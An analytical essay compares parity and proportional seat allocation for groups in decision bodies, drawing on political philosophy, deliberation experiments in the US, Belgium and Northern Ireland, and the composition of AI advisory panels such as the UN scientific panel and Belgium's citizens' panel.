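Where groups can choose, they have a reason to vote as blocs. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2022), in *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma*, show that casting all its votes together is a group's best strategy whatever the others do, as long as no group has half of the votes. Yet every group would be better off under some other arrangement. Their example uses Florida, New York and Wyoming, with 29, 29 and 3 votes. They score each state by the share of its voters who get the result they want minus the share who don't, averaged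 over possible elections:

| How the states vote | Florida | New York | Wyoming |
|---|---|---|---|
| As blocs | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Votes split in proportion to each state's voters | 0.332 | 0.332 | 0.034 |
| Equal votes per state, split in the same way | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.271 |

Under bloc voting, Wyoming has as much influence as the large states because any two states can win. When states split their votes, Wyoming loses nearly all of its influence unless it has as many votes as each large state. A small group that relies on being a needed ally is therefore in a weak position if the larger groups stop voting as blocs.

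A group's share of the seats also doesn't determine who sets the agenda or who persuades whom. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment in which people were given blocks of votes and bargained in supervised online chat rooms. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure and a similar index matched the influence people had, while their shares of the votes did not. But the experimenters had deliberately removed most political forces other than vote trading. The result supports the measure for bargaining between blocs, but provides little evidence about a panel whose members are supposed to change their minds.

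## Which principle treats people more fairly?

Every calculation of voting power starts from an aim, such as equal influence for everyone or better results for people who often lose, and choosing that aim is a moral question. The usual case for proportional representation rests on the equality of persons, while the case for parity rests either on an agreement between the groups or on the position of a minority that always loses. A third argument, that power should follow what people have at stake, supports neither rule in general.

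### Equal persons

The argument for proportion is short:

1. Every person's interests and judgment count equally.
2. A group has no claim to seats beyond the claims of its members.
3. When groups differ in size, parity gives members of the smaller group more representation per head.
4. Therefore seats should follow the number of people in each group.

In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano (2015) defends equal votes without assuming that everyone is equally wise. He argues that people disagree about justice and that limited experience biases everyone's view of it. Equal votes let people see that others treat them as equals even when they lose. Giving some people more votes requires a standard for who deserves them, and people will disagree about that standard too. Christiano is replying to a proposal to give more competent people extra votes,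 but the same problem arises with groups. In Lebanon, for example, someone had to decide that six small churches should share one seat. Proportional seats also require a list of groups, but they avoid the dispute over how much extra each group deserves.

Any fixed list of groups can leave people out, whether the rule is parity or proportional representation. The Italian province of South Tyrol divided public posts proportionally among German, Italian and Ladin speakers, and people who refused to declare a group in the census could not stand for office. Stojanović describes how Alex Langer, who led the objectors, lost his teaching post in 1981. Bosnia and Herzegovina follows parity in its three-member presidency, which is reserved for a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that the country's rules discriminated against Jews, Roma and others.

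Parity does make it easier for a faction to exercise power in its group's name. Suppose that one faction makes up 60 per cent of the smaller group in the ten-seat body and fills all of that group's seats. Under parity, the faction has five seats and can block every decision with only 24 per cent of the population. Under proportional representation, it has four seats and needs an ally. Electing a group's members proportionally, or drawing them by lot, reduces this danger but does not remove it. Two groups can also claim to represent the same people. Black women in the US Congress could join both the Black caucus and the women's caucus, but the political scientist Jane Mansbridge (2023) notes in *"A Contingent 'Yes'" Revisited* that they still needed caucuses of their own.

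One weakness in the argument for proportion is that counting everyone's interests equally leads to equal power only if a decision affects everyone about equally. Christiano accepts this. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), he says that equal votes are particularly suitable in what he calls a common world, where nearly all of each person's basic interests are bound up with everyone else's. He thinks many states come close, with 80 to 90 per cent of their people in such a world. That is a strong reason to start from equal votes in national politics, but not to insist on them for every decision.

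### Groups as partners

Defenders of parity can deny that a group's claims are only those of its members:

1. The groups created their joint government by agreement, and each could have refused.
2. The agreement gave them equal seats.
3. A partner may not rewrite the terms merely because it has grown.
4. Therefore the seats should stay equal whatever happens to the population.

Mansbridge accepts a version of this. She usually thinks the case for giving a group seats depends on circumstances, such as how much its members distrust the majority. But if a treaty gives a group a specific right to representation regardless of its size, and does not violate human rights, she thinks the treaty should prevail. She has Indigenous peoples in mind and says the injustice of settler colonialism makes their claim far stronger. She would have serious concerns if a dominant group claimed that only people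 of its own "blood" could represent it.

A treaty can set any split, however. Cyprus's constitution fixed a 70/30 split, so respect for agreements doesn't by itself favour equal halves. Equality is usually justified by each group's right to refuse to join, but that right doesn't entitle a group to half the votes on everything the union later does. For example, two companies may both have to consent to a merger, but afterwards the shareholders vote in proportion to their shares.

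Anyone who relies on an agreement must also accept the rest of it, including the linked guarantees in Belgium's 1970 bargain. In Lebanon, the members of parliament who met at Taif agreed to divide seats equally between Christians and Muslims, and to replace that arrangement later. Honoring their agreement would mean starting the transition it promised.

Agreements also bind people who never made them. Most Belgians alive today were not adults in 1970. A defender can reply that a people outlives its members, as a state does when it honours old treaties. That is a reasonable answer to a government that wants to drop its obligations overnight, but a less convincing reason never to renegotiate them.

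Partnership might not need a founding treaty. Christiano says an empire or a very deeply divided federal state may contain several common worlds, especially if the central government does little beyond collecting revenue and organising defence. He suggests fair international negotiation as a guide for settling the matters that people in separate common worlds still share. This comes close to a theory of a union of peoples, although he doesn't say the negotiators should have equal votes. He also thinks modern states usually draw everyone into shared systems of law, education and infrastructure, which weakens the case for partnership over time.

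On this view, whether a group is a separate partner depends on how far decisions shared with others affect its members' interests. A common language or religion is not enough. Belgium's language communities look like partners on schools, which they run separately, but much more like one society on federal pensions.

### A minority that always loses

The other argument for parity begins with the value of a vote:

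1. An equal vote matters because it gives people some means of affecting the law and recognises them as equals.
2. A group that loses every vote, or nearly every vote, lacks those means.
3. Majority rule therefore fails to treat its members as equals, although each of them has a vote.
4. So the rules must change until the group has some real influence.

Christiano calls such a group a persistent minority. It is usually found where society divides into insular groups with few preferences in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy, the majority may sincerely try to treat the minority well, but by its own idea of good treatment, which the minority never shares.

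Lack of influence seems a better test of whether a group is a persistent minority than the number of defeats. The smaller bloc in the 6–4 body can get its way half the time because the larger one agrees with it. Christiano's definition counts defeats, so it would not cover this group. But his reason for concern, that a persistent minority has no means of affecting the law, still fully applies, since the bloc's four votes never change a result.

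The argument is a good objection to simple majority rule, but parity does not follow from it. Christiano's own remedies are partial autonomy and strong rights of consultation. A double majority on certain subjects would also give the group influence, and seats can remain proportional under all three. Lijphart recommends parity in response to much the same worry, but parity is only one way to address it, and a drastic one if the group is very small. Some protections require no seats. *When Should the Majority Rule?* (2025) reports a broad consensus that civil liberties must always be protected, but disagreement over the value of protecting legislative minorities.

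Others disagree about whether majority rule is at fault. Abizadeh (2021), in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that political equality sometimes requires formally unequal procedures, such as federal ones, because equal votes ignore the power a group gets from its numbers. Stojanović (2026), in *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution*, replies that frequent referendums by simple majority can solve the problem, because everyone has several identities and members of a language minority will sometimes win as farmers, tenants or parents.

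This reply works well on questions such as transport, where people within each group disagree. It doesn't help much when the question is the language of the minority's schools and the minority all vote the same way. Winning a vote on road tolls does little to make up for losing that one, which suggests that fairness depends on how much each decision matters as well as on how often a group wins.

### What people have at stake

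Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, build their whole theory on this idea. Despite the title, they mean power in proportion to stakes, not seats in proportion to population. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Equal respect requires equal consideration of people's interests.
2. Many decisions affect some people far more than others.
3. Equal votes on such decisions let people with little to lose overrule people with a great deal to lose.
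4. Therefore each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it.

A person's stake is the difference the decision makes to their interests, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey understand as human flourishing rather than money. Feeling strongly about an issue does not by itself give someone a stake in it. They also appeal to autonomy, since having more power over what affects them most gives people more control over their own lives. Equal votes in a national election fit the principle because everyone's stakes are roughly equal. Local government and personal freedoms also fit it. Nobody else has a comparable stake in what a person thinks or where she lives, so the decision should be hers.

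Suppose a change would benefit six people by one unit each and harm four people by two units each. If votes count equally, it passes by six to four, though the total loss of eight exceeds the total gain of six. If each vote is weighted by the voter's stake, the change fails by eight to six. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove more generally that if people vote according to their interests, and their weights equal their stakes in the choice between two options, the option with the larger total benefit wins. The calculation can give priority to the worst-off by treating a gain to them as larger. A vote is still necessary, because officials may know that a new road affects one village most without knowing whether the villagers want it.

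In this theory, proportional representation suits groups whose members have equal stakes. Parity suits groups of different sizes only if the smaller group's members have proportionately more at stake, much as in Barberà and Jackson's model. A group's stakes change from one question to the next, so no fixed split can be right for every question.

The stakes are hard to measure. Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer their principle as a guideline and link the measurement of stakes to a theory of justice, so people who disagree about justice will disagree about stakes too. Even writers who want to weight votes by how much a decision affects people don't agree on the method. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby think Brighouse and Fleurbaey's version faces serious objections and defend another.

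Groups also have a reason to exaggerate how much they have to lose, because persuading the organisers can gain them weight. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that nobody gains by voting insincerely once the weights are fixed, but this doesn't cover the earlier stage, when the weights are being set. Ignoring mere strength of feeling would help if feelings and interests were easy to separate, but in religion they often aren't, because what looks to outsiders like taking offence may be part of how a believer lives.

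Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let power vary with people's moral competence only where there is a publicly defensible way to measure it, as with an age limit for voting. The same test would be sensible for stakes. It would allow extra power for people whose homes a dam would flood, but not a ranking of religions by how deeply their members care. It is also a reason to prefer rules for whole categories of decision over a separate weight for each person.

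### Being heard and being counted

Members of a governing body speak as well as vote. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, argues that having members who share a group's experience matters far more for discussion than for voting. Such members help most when the group distrusts outsiders, or when its interests have not yet become clear political positions, as was once true of sexual harassment.

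Mansbridge says that, for discussion, a body should ideally have at least one member who can speak for each group that might add something relevant. This answers critics who ask why left-handed people and redheads shouldn't have seats too. Left-handed people may well have something to add on the design of surgical tools, but having red hair is rarely relevant to any subject.

A single member may not be enough to show that people in a group disagree with each other. An article in The Conversation about citizens' assemblies argues that disadvantaged groups need enough members for others to take their opinions and internal differences seriously. For small groups such as homeless people, this can require far more seats than their share of the population would give them. The article quotes the political theorist Anne Phillips, who is concerned with urgent cases of exclusion rather than with whether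 a legislature resembles the population.

The philosopher Will Kymlicka takes a similar position. As Mansbridge notes, he calls the general idea that a legislature should mirror the population untenable, but he still defends reserved seats. These views are consistent if the seats are meant to end a group's exclusion, which requires a minimum number of members rather than an exact share.

A tenth speaker who makes the same point adds little to a discussion, but when a body votes on conflicting interests, the tenth vote counts as much as the first. Extra members who do no harm in discussion can therefore change who wins a vote. If people's stakes are about equal, seats in proportion to population are the fairer starting point for voting.

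A body that only advises can give small groups as many seats as they need to be heard, as long as nobody presents its vote totals as public opinion. The article in The Conversation suggests publishing separate majority and minority reports instead of pressing for consensus. Separate reports would let readers see who disagreed and why.

A body that makes decisions also has to justify how it allocates votes. It could give small groups extra members and scale their votes down, but people who have argued as equals for several days may reasonably object to having only a fifth of a vote each. It would be better for a panel with extra seats for small groups to draft the options and for a proportional body to choose between them, with a special majority for subjects on which a minority has much more to lose. If an authority has promised to adopt whatever a panel recommends, the panel is in effect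 deciding, and the allocation of its seats needs the same justification.

### Pictures of a small faith's founder

Suppose that a company has to decide whether its AI model may draw the founder of a faith with 2 per cent of the population. Of every 1,000 people, 20 follow the faith and 980 do not. The company is considering two rules, either of which would replace a policy of drawing whatever users request. The narrow rule would refuse only degrading pictures of the founder, and the broad rule would refuse all pictures. It surveys everyone, with these invented results:

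| | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Support among followers | 95% | 70% |
| Support among others | 40% | 10% |
| Result if each person counts equally | 41.1%, fails | 11.2%, fails |
| Result if each group counts equally | 67.5%, passes | 40%, fails |
| How many times larger a follower's stake must be for the rule to pass | 10.9 | 98 |

The last row comes from weighting each follower's answer by *s* and everyone else's by 1. The narrow rule has 19 followers and 392 others in favour, and one follower and 588 others against. It passes if 19*s* + 392 is greater than *s* + 588, so *s* must be above 10.9.

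Neither rule passes under equality of persons, since a majority opposes both, but the narrow one passes under parity. However, giving the groups equal weight counts each follower 49 times as much as anyone else on either rule. If 95 per cent of followers had also wanted the broad rule, it would have passed under parity with 52.5 per cent of the weighted vote, even though nine in ten other people opposed it.

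**The stakes principle** requires judging each rule separately. Most people lose little if a model won't draw degrading pictures, although satirists lose more, and followers may be harassed with such pictures, so a ratio above 11 is plausible for the narrow rule. The broad rule would also affect teachers, historians and artists, as well as the three in ten followers who don't want it, perhaps because their branch of the faith has its own tradition of painting the founder. The ratio of 98 needed for the broad rule is very hard to defend, so the principle probably favours the narrow one.

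**The partnership argument** doesn't apply, because the faith and the rest of the public never agreed to govern the model together. One defeat also doesn't make followers **a persistent minority**. If they lost every vote about religion, Christiano's remedies would be consultation and partial autonomy, for example a stricter setting for the faith's own schools. But that setting would not stop other people from making degrading pictures and sending them to followers.

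In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose letting different AI systems follow different standards where one group's use does others little harm of this kind, and seeking negotiated standards where it does them a lot. They also criticise giving equal weight to all the preferences a developer collects. One argument for equal weights comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who imagined people choosing without knowing who they would turn out to be. But his argument concerns people's welfare, not their votes. A loss ten times as large still counts ten times as much in the total, so the argument is closer to the stakes principle than to one equal vote each.

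As one alternative, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest letting copyright holders veto a majority that would enjoy copies of their work. Followers of the faith might ask for the same power. But a religious founder is also part of other people's history, and a veto would give the faith control over all of it, whereas an author's claim covers only her own work. For serious disagreements about harm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention giving all the weight to the person with the strongest objection. That rule would reward exaggeration more than any other, and a determined satirist could use it as easily as a believer.

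Their best argument for unequal weights is that the people most affected by a harm are often better informed about it. If most of the people who rate a model's answers don't notice an insult to a minority, equal weighting will train the model to repeat it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would normally let experts persuade others rather than give the experts more votes, but they allow that this may be different when people want the same thing and differ only in knowledge.

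Once the company has adopted the narrow rule, deciding which pictures count as degrading is close to that exception. Followers know far more about this, so their judgments should have much more than 2 per cent of the weight. But people's interests conflict over whether to adopt the rule at all, so everyone's answer to that question should count. Followers should get extra weight there only as far as the company can publicly defend the claim that they have more at stake.

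A panel of 50 people advising on the rule would have one follower under proportional representation and 25 under parity. A single follower could not show that followers disagree about the broad rule, and 25 would leave little room for everyone else. Five followers drawn at random would include both opinions about 83 per cent of the time. That seems enough for a panel that only advises. If the panel also made the final decision, giving followers five votes would need further justification.

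## Does a group's number of seats change how a panel deliberates?

Giving a small faith five seats on a panel of 50 helps only if those five people speak and the others listen. Experiments with discussion groups suggest that the number of seats affects who speaks, but the decision rule can matter just as much.

### Speaking time in groups of five

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, ran 94 five-person discussion groups. They randomly assigned each group a number of women, from none to five, and a decision rule, either majority or unanimity. Each group had to choose the "most just" way to redistribute income, from letting everyone keep what they earned to sharing everything equally. The groups talked for 25 minutes on average, then voted by secret ballot. Members then earned money by correcting spelling mistakes and divided it in the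 way their group had chosen.

If everyone spoke equally, each person would take 20 per cent of the time. These were the average shares per person in the mixed groups:

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
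| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke for 60 per cent as long as the average man, and the gap disappeared only when women had four of the five seats. Under unanimity, the gap was not statistically significant with one or two women, but it was larger and significant with three or four.

Karpowitz and colleagues attribute this to the expectations each rule creates. Under unanimity, any member can prevent a decision, so the others have to find out what everyone thinks, including those who are outnumbered. Under majority rule, three people who agree can ignore the other two, who then have less reason to speak. Unanimity also helped outnumbered men. A lone man took 28.9 per cent of the speaking time under unanimity and 18.3 per cent under majority rule.

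The gap under unanimity widened largely because there were fewer men to share the time the women left. The average woman took between 17 and 18 per cent of the time however many women there were. Under majority rule, by contrast, the number of women made a large difference to how much each of them spoke.

Switching from majority rule to unanimity raised a lone woman's share of speaking time from 13.0 to 17.9 per cent. Adding a second woman under majority rule raised each woman's share less, to 16.6 per cent, but gave the two women 33 per cent between them. If the aim is for each member to feel able to speak, changing the decision rule may be enough. A group needs more seats if it needs more time to make its arguments, or if its members disagree among themselves.

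After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. Where women were outnumbered, with a little under 30 per cent of the seats, a woman came first, alone or tied, in 25 per cent of groups under unanimity but only 13 per cent under majority rule. Under majority rule, a woman never came first if she was the only woman in her group. Where women outnumbered men, with about 70 per cent of the seats, a woman came first in 73 per cent of groups under majority rule and 53 per cent under unanimity. Differences in speaking time accounted for about 59 per cent of the combined effect of numbers and decision rule on influence. Interruptions may be part of the reason. *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, by Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, found that when women were few and the majority decided, they faced a negative balance of interruptions while speaking and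 then lost influence.

These results are evidence against a single critical number above which a minority is heard. The European Union and the United Nations, among others, have called for women to have at least 30 per cent of the seats in political bodies. In this experiment, 40 per cent was not enough to close the gap under majority rule, while a single woman came close to an equal share under unanimity. The result for three women under majority rule also contradicted the researchers' prediction that women would gain as their numbers rose. The researchers suggest that women may need a large majority to overcome the disadvantage, or that the result may be noise, because each combination had only six to ten groups.

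The experiment has other limits. All the participants were white, the groups had no moderator to bring in quieter members, and women might speak more on a subject that people associate less with men. A group of five can't have equal numbers of men and women, so the researchers could not test parity. In any case, men and women each make up about half of the population, so parity and proportional representation would give them nearly the same number of seats. The results show how numbers affect discussion, but a language or religious minority might respond differently.

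### Dutch and French speakers on Belgium's future

In 2010, after a dispute over the electoral district around Brussels had brought down the Belgian government, Caluwaerts and Deschouwer tested whether ordinary Dutch and French speakers could discuss the country's future together (*Building bridges across political divides*, 2013). According to their Dutch-language summary, *Bruggen bouwen over politieke breuklijnen* (2015), they brought together 83 people in nine groups. Some groups were all Dutch-speaking, some all French-speaking and some mixed. The groups decided by simple majority, by two thirds or unanimously.

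Caluwaerts and Deschouwer analysed the transcripts and found that the quality of discussion was higher in mixed groups, whatever the decision rule. They had expected these groups to be less respectful, rational and open, because in Lijphart's theory of power-sharing, leaders bridge the divides between groups while citizens stay in the background. The quality of discussion was also significantly higher under a two-thirds or unanimity rule than under a simple majority, probably because members had to persuade more people.

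The experiment had only nine groups, one for each combination of language makeup and decision rule, so a few unusually constructive or hostile people could have affected the comparison. It also compared mixed groups with single-language groups, not equal mixtures with unequal ones. The results are a reason for Belgians to put both language groups in the same room, but they don't show how many seats each should have.

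An experiment in Poland offers some support for the main result. Van der Does and Mazepus (2024), in *Does Party Identification Matter for Deliberation?*, conclude from it that people who do not see each other as members of the same group can still deliberate, at least in some settings.

Both the American and the Belgian experiments suggest that a demanding decision rule improves discussion for people who are outnumbered. Deadlock, the usual drawback of such rules, matters less on a panel that only advises. But Karpowitz and colleagues note that unanimity may also pressure a minority to give in at the end, so more speaking time does not guarantee the minority a better result.

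### Catholic and Protestant parents in Omagh

In a Deliberative Poll, organizers survey a random sample of people, invite them to discuss the subject with each other and with experts, and then survey the participants again. Stanford University's *Deliberative Polling® on Education Policy in Omagh, Northern Ireland* describes the Omagh poll of 27 January 2007 as the first in a deeply divided society. *Deliberating across Deep Divides* (Luskin, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2014) examines how Catholic and Protestant parents there discussed the future of local schools, and how the day changed their views of the schools and of each other.

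*How Can You Think That?* (2013), which uses data from the same poll, reports that 124 of the 568 parents interviewed took part. Some of the results are in *A Deliberative Poll on Education* (2018), a presentation by Newcastle University, Stanford University and Queen's University Belfast. Catholics were 63 per cent of the participants and Protestants 34 per cent, compared with 68 and 29 per cent in the census. The panel was close to proportional, with representation ratios of 0.93 for Catholics and 1.17 for Protestants.

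| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Catholics who thought Protestants open to reason | 33% | 56% |
| Protestants who thought Catholics open to reason | 37% | 46% |
| Catholics who thought Protestants trustworthy | 49% | 58% |
| Protestants who thought Catholics trustworthy | 47% | 62% |
| Support for keeping all existing types of school | 60% | 43% |
| Support for separate junior and senior high schools | 40% | 58% |
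| Support for mixed classes when schools form partnerships | 79% | 80% |

Parents' average share of correct answers to seven factual questions also rose, from 22 to 50 per cent. Their opinions changed most on how to organise schools by age and type. Support for mixed classes, the proposal most closely connected with the religious divide, was already high and hardly changed.

Each side came to think better of the other, which is encouraging, but the poll was an easier test than it sounds. *How Can You Think That?* points out that Catholics and Protestants did not hold very different positions on these school issues. Parents willing to spend a day in discussion may also have been more open to the other community than those who stayed at home. The poll shows that people can work across a religious divide on a shared problem, but it is much weaker evidence about questions on which the two communities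 want opposite things.

*How Can You Think That?* also predicts that people will learn more opposing arguments when they meet more opponents. The chance of meeting one is highest when the two sides of a debate are equal in number. In the ten-seat body used earlier, 25 of the 45 possible pairs of members include one from each side if the split is 5–5, 24 if it is 6–4, and only nine if it is 9–1. Moving to parity from a 6–4 split therefore adds very little contact between the sides, but it could add much more when one group is very small.

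But this prediction concerns the sides of a debate, which in Omagh did not follow religion. Equal numbers of Catholics and Protestants would not have guaranteed equal numbers for and against any proposal. Seating also matters, since large panels often hold much of their discussion in small groups. If a minority has four of 40 seats, the organisers could put one of its members at each of four tables, or two members at each of two tables. Karpowitz's results suggest avoiding tables with only one minority member if the tables decide by majority.

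### What the panel is for

Whether a panel should match the population depends on what its organisers want to learn from it, as Steel, Bolduc and colleagues (2020) argue in *Rethinking Representation and Diversity in Deliberative Minipublics*. They distinguish three purposes:

| Purpose | Example | Suitable make-up |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate what the public would want if it were informed | A 2007 poll on electricity in Vermont | In proportion to the population |
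| Discover the range of people's hopes and concerns | Focus groups on genetic research in British Columbia | Every relevant perspective, in whatever proportions |
| Develop new recommendations | Neighbourhood budgeting in Guelph, Ontario | Usually a compromise between the other two |

Suppose a panel has 50 seats and the public holds 15 relevant perspectives, two of which together account for 80 per cent of people. A proportional panel gives those two 40 seats and leaves ten for the other 13, so at least three perspectives have no representative. This is a serious fault if the panel's task is to find problems officials have missed. If the task is to estimate public opinion, leaving out a perspective that few people hold matters much less, and adding members to represent it would make the estimate worse.

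Giving the extra members' answers less weight would correct the final count but would not undo their influence on what others came to think during the discussion.

Steel and colleagues also argue that inequality can justify extra places for marginalised groups whatever the purpose. Some of their examples only restore proportion. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the population but is half as likely to accept an invitation, sending it 10 per cent of the invitations should fill about 5 per cent of the panel. Other examples go further, such as giving poorer residents extra seats on a budget panel because they depend more on public services and have less influence elsewhere. These measures overrepresent the group and need a stronger justification, such as the arguments from stakes or exclusion in the previous section.

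The difficulty is deciding which perspectives or groups are relevant. Three characteristics with two categories each produce eight combinations, and a fourth makes it 16, so the combinations soon outnumber the seats. Steel and colleagues recommend that organisers state their purpose openly and say so when a panel's results do not show what the whole public would choose. That seems sensible, especially when one panel is meant to serve several purposes.

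### How closely can a small panel match the public?

Even a carefully proportional panel measures public opinion poorly if it is small. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, report that the median panel in an OECD database has 40 members. If 60 per cent of the public supports a policy, support in random samples of this size will usually fall between 45 and 75 per cent. Reducing the margin of error from 15 points to about five requires a sample of more than 370 people.

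Once members start talking, their opinions are no longer independent, and one persuasive person can move a whole panel. Spada and Peixoto compare a panel to a single group in a medical trial. To find out what the public would conclude after deliberating, organisers would need to run several separate panels and see how far their conclusions differed. In their view, quotas and supermajority rules do not solve this problem.

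In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) found that panels filled by demographic quotas can match the opinions of the pool they are drawn from no better than panels chosen at random. They drew 250 panels of 40 from 1,151 respondents to a British survey and measured how closely each panel matched the whole pool's concern about climate change. With random selection, on average about 3.8 of the 40 members would have had to be replaced for an exact match. Quotas for seven characteristics, including age, gender and education, made no difference. Adding party quotas reduced the figure only to 3.6, while quotas for climate concern itself reduced it to 1.4.

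They also asked the same 1,151 people, and 576 others in a second survey, which of two imaginary assembly members would represent them better. For a general assembly, sharing the respondent's party mattered most. For a climate assembly, party mattered most when the profiles showed both party and climate concern, and climate concern mattered most when they left out party. Demographic characteristics had smaller effects, which varied among respondents. For the general assembly, women were 12 percentage points less likely to choose a member of a different gender, and men were five points less likely.

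This evidence is about who people want to speak for them. It doesn't settle how many seats each group should have, because respondents judged one person at a time, never a whole panel. One respondent doubted that a representative's ethnicity, gender or disability mattered, "apart from ensuring that there is representation from these groups". That person could, without contradiction, choose a representative by opinion and still object to a panel with no disabled members.

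These findings weaken the case for exact proportion. If the sampling error is 15 points, moving two seats out of 40 to a small group does little harm to an already rough measure. The findings do not support parity, which would move 16 seats in a population divided 90 to 10. Spada and Peixoto prefer to justify small panels by the particular exclusion they correct, or by their ability to stop organised minorities from dominating. Correcting an exclusion fits a guaranteed minimum number of seats for a group that other institutions ignore.

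### The missing comparison

None of these researchers compared equal and proportional panels on the same question. Their results therefore don't show whether parity would give a minority more influence over a panel's recommendations, or whether members of the larger group would resent it and listen less. The results also provide little evidence about groups with 2 or 5 per cent of the population, for which the two rules differ most.

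A direct test would not have to be large. If a population is divided 75 to 25, a panel of eight could have six members from the larger group and two from the smaller under proportional representation, or four from each under parity. Researchers could assign people to these panels at random, and have half the panels of each kind decide by majority and the other half unanimously. With eight panels for each of the four combinations, the test would need 256 people, a little over half as many as Karpowitz and colleagues recruited. Researchers could then measure how long members speak, whether they change their views, and what the panels recommend.

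They would also have to ask people outside the groups what they thought of the result. Spada and Peixoto cite an experiment by Germann in which even a small loss of representativeness made the public see a panel as less legitimate. Equal seats might therefore improve the discussion but make its conclusions harder for everyone else to accept.

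## How do panels on AI divide their seats?

Within a single country, organisers of panels on AI have mostly tried to match the population, apart from a few groups that they overrepresent on purpose. When a panel covers several countries, they have often ignored differences in population between those countries. None of the bodies in the table can decide how an AI model behaves, and governments and companies are free to ignore their advice.

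| Body | Who chose the members | Groups with set numbers | Equal or proportional? | What it could decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI, 2026 (40 people) | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Nationalities, with at most two members each | Neither, but the UN aimed for balance between regions and sexes | The content of its own reports |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 (60) | A lottery among volunteers | Language, region, sex, age, education and others | Proportional, with extra seats for young people | Advice to Belgium and the EU |
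| Stanford–Meta forum on chatbots, 2023 (1,545) | A polling firm, among volunteers in countries that Meta picked | Countries | Equal targets for each country | Advice to Meta |
| Stanford–Meta forum on AI wearables, 2025 (580) | Stanford and polling firms | Countries | Fairly close to equal | Advice to Meta |
| OpenAI survey, 2025 (over 1,000) | OpenAI | A survey, so no seats | – | Nothing, as OpenAI chose which changes to make |

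### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to write a yearly assessment of the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military. The panel assesses evidence and does not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy (United Nations, *FAQ*), so it has no authority over how any model behaves.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places. The UN assessed their expertise and looked for a balance of disciplines, regions, sexes, and developed and developing countries. The 40 members are 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two of any nationality. They began three-year terms in February 2026.

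The nationalities listed by IISD (2026), a research institute for sustainable development, cover 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and the other 34 countries have one. On rounded population estimates for 2026, proportional seats would look very different:

| Country | Share of world population | Seats by population | Actual seats | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
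| India | 17.8% | 7.1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| China | 17.0% | 6.8 | 2 | 0.29 |
| United States | 4.2% | 1.7 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 0.0006% | 0.0002 | 1 | Over 4,000 |

If seats were proportional to population, India and China would have about seven members each and the United States two. The limit of two per nationality therefore keeps India and China far below their proportional share but does not reduce that of the United States.

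Regional balance also left the regions with unequal numbers of seats. By UN regional group, the list has 15 members from Western Europe and associated countries (including the United States, Canada and Australia), ten from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. Parity would give each region eight seats, while dividing seats by population would give Asia and the Pacific about 23 and the Western group about five. The Western group has more seats than it would get under either rule, probably because so many AI researchers work there.

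These departures from population shares are easier to defend in a body that weighs evidence than in a parliament. Members serve in a personal capacity, and a seventh Indian expert would probably add less to an assessment than the only expert from Ethiopia or Chile. But members also choose which subjects to examine in depth, and a panel with few people from poorer countries might overlook problems that matter most there. At the vote on the appointments, reported in UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), China's representative urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and Iran's said developing countries must be heard.

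The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions. The United States voted against, mainly because it thought the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. Britain asked the panel's members to agree on a procedure for handling disagreements and to publish it. That procedure could matter as much as the regional balance, because it affects whether a minority's view appears in the report.

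### Belgium's citizens' panel

Belgium gives Dutch and French speakers equal numbers of ministers, but it chose proportional representation for its citizens' panel on AI. The foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, convened the panel during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the EU in 2024, and its 60 members met over three weekends. The ministry set a language criterion of 60 per cent Dutch speakers and 40 per cent French speakers. According to the organisers' report, published by Missions Publiques, they wanted the panel to be "as faithful a reflection of the Belgian population as possible".

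The draw produced 35 Dutch speakers and 25 French speakers, with representation ratios of 0.97 and 1.04. The report gives the French-speaking share as 32 per cent, but 25 of 60 is 42 per cent. The organisers also wanted two members from the German-speaking community and sent 200 extra letters there. Two of the 60 seats would have been about five times the community's share of the population. The final count lists all 60 members as Dutch or French speakers, so any German speakers must be among them.

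Young people were the main exception to proportional representation. The organisers reserved about a third of the panel for people aged 16 to 24, partly because many would soon vote in a European election for the first time, and partly because under-16s had no voice in politics. In the end, 23 members, or 38 per cent of the panel, were in this age group, about three times its share of Belgians aged 16 and over.

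The panel wrote nine messages for the EU and the Belgian government, including a call to treat deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings) as a higher risk than EU law does. Members approved the final text almost unanimously, with three minor comments. Moving five seats from Dutch to French speakers would have created parity but probably not changed the result. French speakers have little need for the protection they have in the cabinet when a panel only gives advice and its subject doesn't divide the two language groups.

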